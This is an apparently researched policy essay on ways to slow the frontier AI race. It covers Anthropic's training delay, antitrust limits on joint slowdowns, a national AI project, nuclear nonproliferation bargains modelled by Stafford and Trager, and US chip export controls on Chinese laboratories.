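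Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, though it may use it for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The longer wait could matter a good deal because Anthropic's recent internal models appeared only a month or two apart, so a laboratory might have trained a successor before it could use the previous model to help with research.

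The six-week delay was already partly known. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had told investors in its October filing that it had postponed a training run for more than a month. Outsiders can't check how long the delay lasts, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. But a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, which is a good reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something.

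Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is modest relative to the pace of the whole frontier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as about 21 months at the earlier rate.

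Anthropic's other research has also continued. It can keep applying reinforcement learning to its existing models, and its compute keeps growing. If its compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute for frontier models generally does, a run that starts in January can be about a fifth larger than one that started in mid-November. Anthropic could then end up with the model it would have trained in January anyway, after a longer gap between models.

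One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. If they stay in safety work, that could slow the company for longer than a late start would.

No rival appears to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits. A Google manager had spoken in September of early signs that AI was improving itself, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have started training those models well before Anthropic disclosed its delay, so the releases don't show how Google reacted. Outsiders would probably have to wait months for evidence that a rival had decided to speed up or slow down.

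Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors had also been able to read about the delay for a month. The price is decent evidence that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

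### Why a slower race might pay

Investors may have had good reason to be calm, since a company that trained new models less often could spend less on research and earn more from the models it already had. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion went to training, research, free users and other uses.

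OpenAI is under more strain. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI may burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than the company had forecast, with expected revenue of $35 billion.

A company that slowed down alone could lose customers, but if all of them slowed down, the same company would still be ahead. Jensen and colleagues model a simple contest in which three laboratories compete for a $900 billion prize and each spends $200 billion on compute. Each has a one-third chance of winning, so it expects to collect $300 billion and make a profit of $100 billion. If they all agreed to halve their spending, their chances would stay the same and each one's expected profit would double to $200 billion.

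The saving would take time to appear. Anthropic has to pay for much of its reserved compute whether or not it uses it, so at first a slowdown would raise profits only if customers bought the capacity no longer used for research. Over several years, laboratories could order fewer chips.

An agreement to slow down need not conflict with private profit, so Anthropic's directors would hardly need the freedom its charter gives them to put safety ahead of shareholders. But each company gains most if its rivals slow down and it doesn't. The prospect of higher profits also makes an agreement look suspicious to competition regulators, because customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for current ones.

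### The competition-law problem

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that encourages joint research only partly protects companies.

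*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026) compares the laboratories' plan to the case of German carmakers who coordinated on emissions technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Both cases involve competitors agreeing to limit how good their products get, although the carmakers held back something that would have helped the public and the laboratories say they would be holding back something dangerous.

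An appeal to safety might not protect the agreement in an American court. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and judge others by a "rule of reason" that weighs their effects on competition. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because companies cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. A laboratory that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

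Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was adequate and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety.

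Kanter's first point is convincing when an unsafe product mainly harms the company's own customers, who can sue or buy elsewhere. It is much weaker when the danger comes from companies racing each other. In Gan's model, a careful laboratory still faces the risk its rivals create by rushing, and its own caution removes only a fraction of the total risk.

Lawfare suggests options narrower than a full exemption. Congress could protect safety cooperation the way it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, or regulators could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. But its 2014 statement on cybersecurity, a likely model, covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on release dates or the pace of development. Guidance also doesn't stop customers from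 suing for damages, which American law triples.

The laboratories could jointly ask Congress for a common rule without permission, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition between them. Each may also decide independently to slow down after watching its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model describes this kind of restraint, which needs no contract or private talks. A public offer to slow down if others do is riskier, because a regulator might treat it as an invitation to collude.

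### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Ferguson's remark about moats expresses a common objection, that the large laboratories could use safety rules to keep newcomers out and limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, criticized Amodei's plan for legislation on similar grounds. He thought that only companies with many lawyers could comply with the rules, which would let incumbents shut out competitors, and that Amodei had not considered who would restrain the regulators.

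Asking whom a particular rule would hold back is more useful than asking about the companies' motives, because a sincere laboratory and a cynical one would both prefer a rule that also binds their rivals.

A limit on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, holds back the leader first. Other companies can keep improving until they reach the limit too, so they gain on the leader while it waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down likewise lets its rival catch up. A fixed waiting period for every laboratory slows leaders and followers alike and may preserve the leader's advantage. Costly audits could protect incumbents more than either measure if small companies had to pay for them long before their models were dangerous.

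Amodei's proposals offer some protection against this. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes shielding companies from liability for harm just because they complied with federal rules. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs that a company mainly seeking a monopoly would presumably try to avoid. But they do little for a startup that can't afford the audits, so a law would still need to exempt companies well behind the frontier.

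The more a rule lets followers catch up, the less it protects American incumbents and the more it helps foreign laboratories. Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, even if American companies solved every problem of trust and competition law between themselves, they could not wait long enough without an agreement with China.

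## Rivalry between states: national projects and technology shared for restraint

A tax, a public stake or an agreement among American companies restrains only the companies it covers. If Chinese laboratories carried on at full speed, such restraint might mainly give China the lead. A government that still wants to slow down could first try to get far enough ahead to do so without being overtaken, perhaps by merging its companies into one national project or cutting off its rival's supply of chips. Or it could offer the rival something in return for holding back, as the nuclear powers did with countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

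### One national project instead of several companies

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. But other people favour nationalisation because they hope that a single public agency, with no competitors at home, would work more slowly.

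There are good reasons to expect a national project to be slow. Merging several companies would take months, and afterwards officials would have to approve decisions that a chief executive now makes alone. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens who might not get security clearances, and others would leave if the government paid them less. The project would also have no American rival to beat, and a race with fewer competitors is slower in Gan's model.

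Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the AI projects of the United States and its allies, gives reasons to think this last effect may not be large. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could restrain several companies by regulation without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

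A national project could be faster mainly because it could pool compute. If three laboratories of equal size merged, the project would have three times as much compute as each had before. At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, a single laboratory would take about eight months to reach that level. If bureaucracy then made the project a quarter slower than the companies had been, it would still take 33 months to lose this head start. If the project were only half as fast, it would take 16 months. A national project could therefore easily speed up the next few models but delay later ones.

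Forethought thinks that speeding up could reduce racing with China, because a country with a longer lead can pause at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But it lists several ways this could fail. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And if American politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause, however long their lead.

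Theft could also shorten the lead. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security, but it would be a more tempting target.

Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that centralisation would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation close to the president. In an online discussion of the note, one reader objected that it left out the most important consideration, which was that centralisation would probably slow progress massively. Another thought the result would depend on how competently the government ran the project. Nobody has merged several frontier laboratories, so the evidence has to come from other technologies.

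### What the Manhattan Project shows about speed

The American atomic bomb is the usual example of a fast government project, but it began slowly. Albert Einstein's letter warning of a possible German bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and the committee he set up in response started with $6,000 for materials. The Army took over in the summer of 1942. About three years later, on 16 July 1945, the project tested its first bomb. By then it had spent nearly $2 billion and, at its peak, employed about 125,000 people.

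Once the project had priority, its managers could avoid many difficult choices. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb material would work best, so the managers built plants for several methods at once, before researchers had finished testing them. Most of the money went to these plants, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The project also coped with two of the problems that critics of nationalisation expect. It made good use of foreign scientists, including refugees from Germany and Italy, and it pursued rival approaches under one management. It was less successful at keeping secrets, since Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

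Public money would probably matter less for AI, which is already well funded. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American national output a year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend nearly six times that much in 2026. A government could still speed up AI development by moving chips from customers to research, or by overriding local objections to data centres and power lines.

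The end of the project gives less reason to hope that a lead will bring restraint. The United States had started the project because it feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, and is the only scientist known to have resigned because the original reason no longer applied. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder than in the weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

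The Allies' overestimate of Germany was harmful. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) explains that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so take more risk than it would if it knew the truth. Better information can lead a state to invest less and take less risk, for instance when it learns that it is far behind and gives up. But better information did not slow the leader in 1944 and 1945.

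This is only one case, and the war with Japan gave the Americans another reason to continue. The pace dropped after that war ended. Many scientists went back to their universities, and in the middle of 1947 the United States had only about 13 bombs. The pace picked up again after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and within five months President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The American programme slowed when the country was at peace and had a monopoly, which is a much stronger position than a lead of several months.

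### Reactors in return for renouncing the bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the United States began to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. A country that accepted this help had to promise to use it peacefully, but it did not have to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

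The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied the help to a wider promise. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries that were allowed to have one and countries that weren't. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the superpowers then revised the draft to win them over.

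Article IV commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty traded technology for restraint, because the United States did not consider itself committed to helping every state that joined, and it helped some that stayed out. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to persuading other countries to sign, whatever the Americans intended.

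About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances are part of the reason, since a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb.

The civilian help may also have made weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later faced a military threat. He argued that reactors and trained staff made a bomb cheaper to build and made leaders more confident of success. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

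Other researchers have questioned how far this finding goes. Some of the link may exist because governments that already want a bomb have a good reason to ask for a reactor. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that the danger came from a narrower kind of help, such as weapon designs or plants that can make bomb material. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes make a state more able to build weapons, but also make a secret effort easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions.

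Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's own data also show that joining the treaty reduced the chance of a weapons programme. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. After the Indian test, most large suppliers began to require states to join a nonproliferation agreement before receiving help. Technology given on that condition may therefore have had quite different effects from technology given without it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate about whether the system has done more harm than good.

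The treaty is weaker evidence that an agreement can slow a leading country. It limited how many countries had nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s.

### When a leader and a laggard can make a deal

Stafford and Trager built a model to find out whether two states racing to develop AI could make a bargain like the nuclear one. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery that moves the frontier may be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states.

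If only one of the two states has a discovery, it gets the full value, and if both have it, they split the value. The state that reaches transformative AI first benefits in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to the strategies they would follow without it, which usually means they race.

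In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods. Each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing −4, in units of the cost of one period's research. The table, calculated from the model's rules, gives each state's gain from keeping to the deal instead of starting a race.

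| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Race |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. If it is two discoveries behind, it does better by accepting the leader's technology in exchange for restraint. It saves the cost of research, still receives a steady supply of technology that the leader has tested, and suffers fewer accidents.

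If the leader keeps a discovery to itself, it gains 0.45 in every later period, worth about 8.6 today, but it starts a race. The leader prefers to share when the laggard is close, because it might lose that race, but prefers to keep the technology when the laggard is three discoveries behind and the danger is small enough.

The range of gaps that allow a deal depends on the stakes and on the value of ordinary discoveries. If the harm from losing the race were only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would never share, because it would have little to fear from the laggard. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If they are worth a great deal, both states race regardless of the gap.

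A single large cash payment from the leader won't stop the laggard from racing, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway, and no court can make a state pay it back. Regular payments can also fail. Suppose the laggard would stop racing for good once it was five discoveries behind. Without shared technology, the gap grows, and at five the leader can stop paying. A laggard that is four behind can see this coming, so it starts to race while it still has a chance. The leader can predict that too, so it won't pay at four, and the same reasoning applies at three and two. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

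Cash payments work in some settings of the model, particularly when discoveries come slowly and the laggard can expect many payments. When ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away, sharing technology works and cash does not.

A deal doesn't require either state to be able to check everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also tested a version in which the laggard could do research secretly, and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries but had to share one on a fixed schedule. A deal was still possible in both, though under fewer settings.

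However, the deal hardly changes the pace of AI development in this model, because the leader keeps doing research in every period. With the numbers above, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average under the deal and only slightly fewer in a race, where the laggard might get there first. The deal halves the number of accidents and removes the leader's fear of losing. A leader that wanted to slow down could then do so safely, but the model doesn't include a choice between speed and care.

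### Whether the deal fits the United States and China

Nobody knows how many discoveries separate American and Chinese laboratories, and even simpler measures of the gap disagree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking and related skills. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the general gap between open and closed models was about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

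The gap in test scores varies even more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind on a benchmark called LiveBench. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap also changes quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on that index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

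This uncertainty is a problem because the bargain works only if the gap is within a certain range. If Chinese leaders thought they were almost level while American leaders thought they were far ahead, both would refuse it.

The value of ordinary AI is probably a greater obstacle. In the 1960s a country could get much of what it wanted from civilian nuclear power without building a bomb. But a country that stopped improving its best AI models would give up a large commercial market and many military uses. In Stafford and Trager's terms, ordinary discoveries may already be so valuable that no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap between the countries. The closer the shared technology is to the frontier, the more it also resembles the sensitive help that Kroenig found dangerous.

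Still, the United States could offer China things other than its newest methods. It could share tested safety techniques or older models, or let Chinese users run stronger models on American servers without learning how they work. It could also let China rent more chips, and end that access if China broke the agreement. But China already gets some of this without promising anything, by studying published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies would have to get better at preventing distillation before the United States could get much restraint in exchange for access to their models.

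China also differs from most of the countries that gave up the bomb, many of which had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. China would have to trust its main rival with a technology that might decide the balance of power between them. Even if China stopped, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, so an American promise to use the lead carefully would be unreliable without a common rule or a national project to enforce it.

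A bargain would be easier if China were not trying very hard to win. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush to build it could provoke the race that Americans fear. If they are right, American restraint would give up less than the usual comparisons of the two countries' models suggest. Relying on this would be risky, however, because China's intentions could change faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

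### What chip controls do to Chinese release cycles

So far, the American government has put much more effort into slowing China than into bargaining with it. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, then loosened the limits on some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, by promising in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) to consider exports case by case.

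Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A new rule reversed much of that policy on 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use controlled chips to provide companies based in China with more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

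The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train frontier AI. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶.

Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, would then come out around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its own flagship, GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

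These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and the rule can't explain all of the delay. Z.ai was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation mostly slows updates to existing models, while losing rented chips slows the large training runs behind flagship releases.

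A longer interval between flagships also doesn't mean progress has slowed by the same proportion. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models around three times as large. John Liu (2026) reported for CNN, in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, that Kimi K3 had already raised doubts about the controls in July because it came so close to the American leaders despite them.

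The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the pressure could later leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The controls may therefore slow Chinese laboratories most in the next year or two, and may give the United States less influence over them after that.

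### Whether a longer lead makes the leader slow down

Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible because a lead gives them room to slow down. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind and keep their present pace. If American laboratories halved their own pace, they would stay ahead for 14 months. If chip controls halved the Chinese pace as well, American laboratories could continue at half speed without losing any of their lead.

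The older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports the same conclusion, since its leader takes more care when its lead is longer. But the controls could also make a bargain less likely. In Stafford and Trager's example, when the laggard goes from two discoveries behind to three, it wants a deal more, but the leader becomes unwilling to share. With a longer lead, the United States would have more freedom to slow down alone and less reason to offer China anything for slowing down too. Frequent changes to the rules don't help either, because a laggard has to believe that the leader will keep supplying what it promised.

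Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that any lead over China would be long enough to make the United States comfortable with slowing down. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would help, but nobody could say how far ahead the country would have to be. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Americans keep finding new reasons to think that China is catching up, even though Chinese models have stayed months behind for the past year. The Manhattan Project gives this argument some support, since its leaders kept going after they learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

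A longer lead also does not reduce the rivalry between American companies. The three laboratories in Gan's model race at full speed even without a foreign competitor. Chip controls could give the American government more time to apply a common rule to its own laboratories without losing the lead to China, but they give OpenAI no reason to slow down while Anthropic continues.
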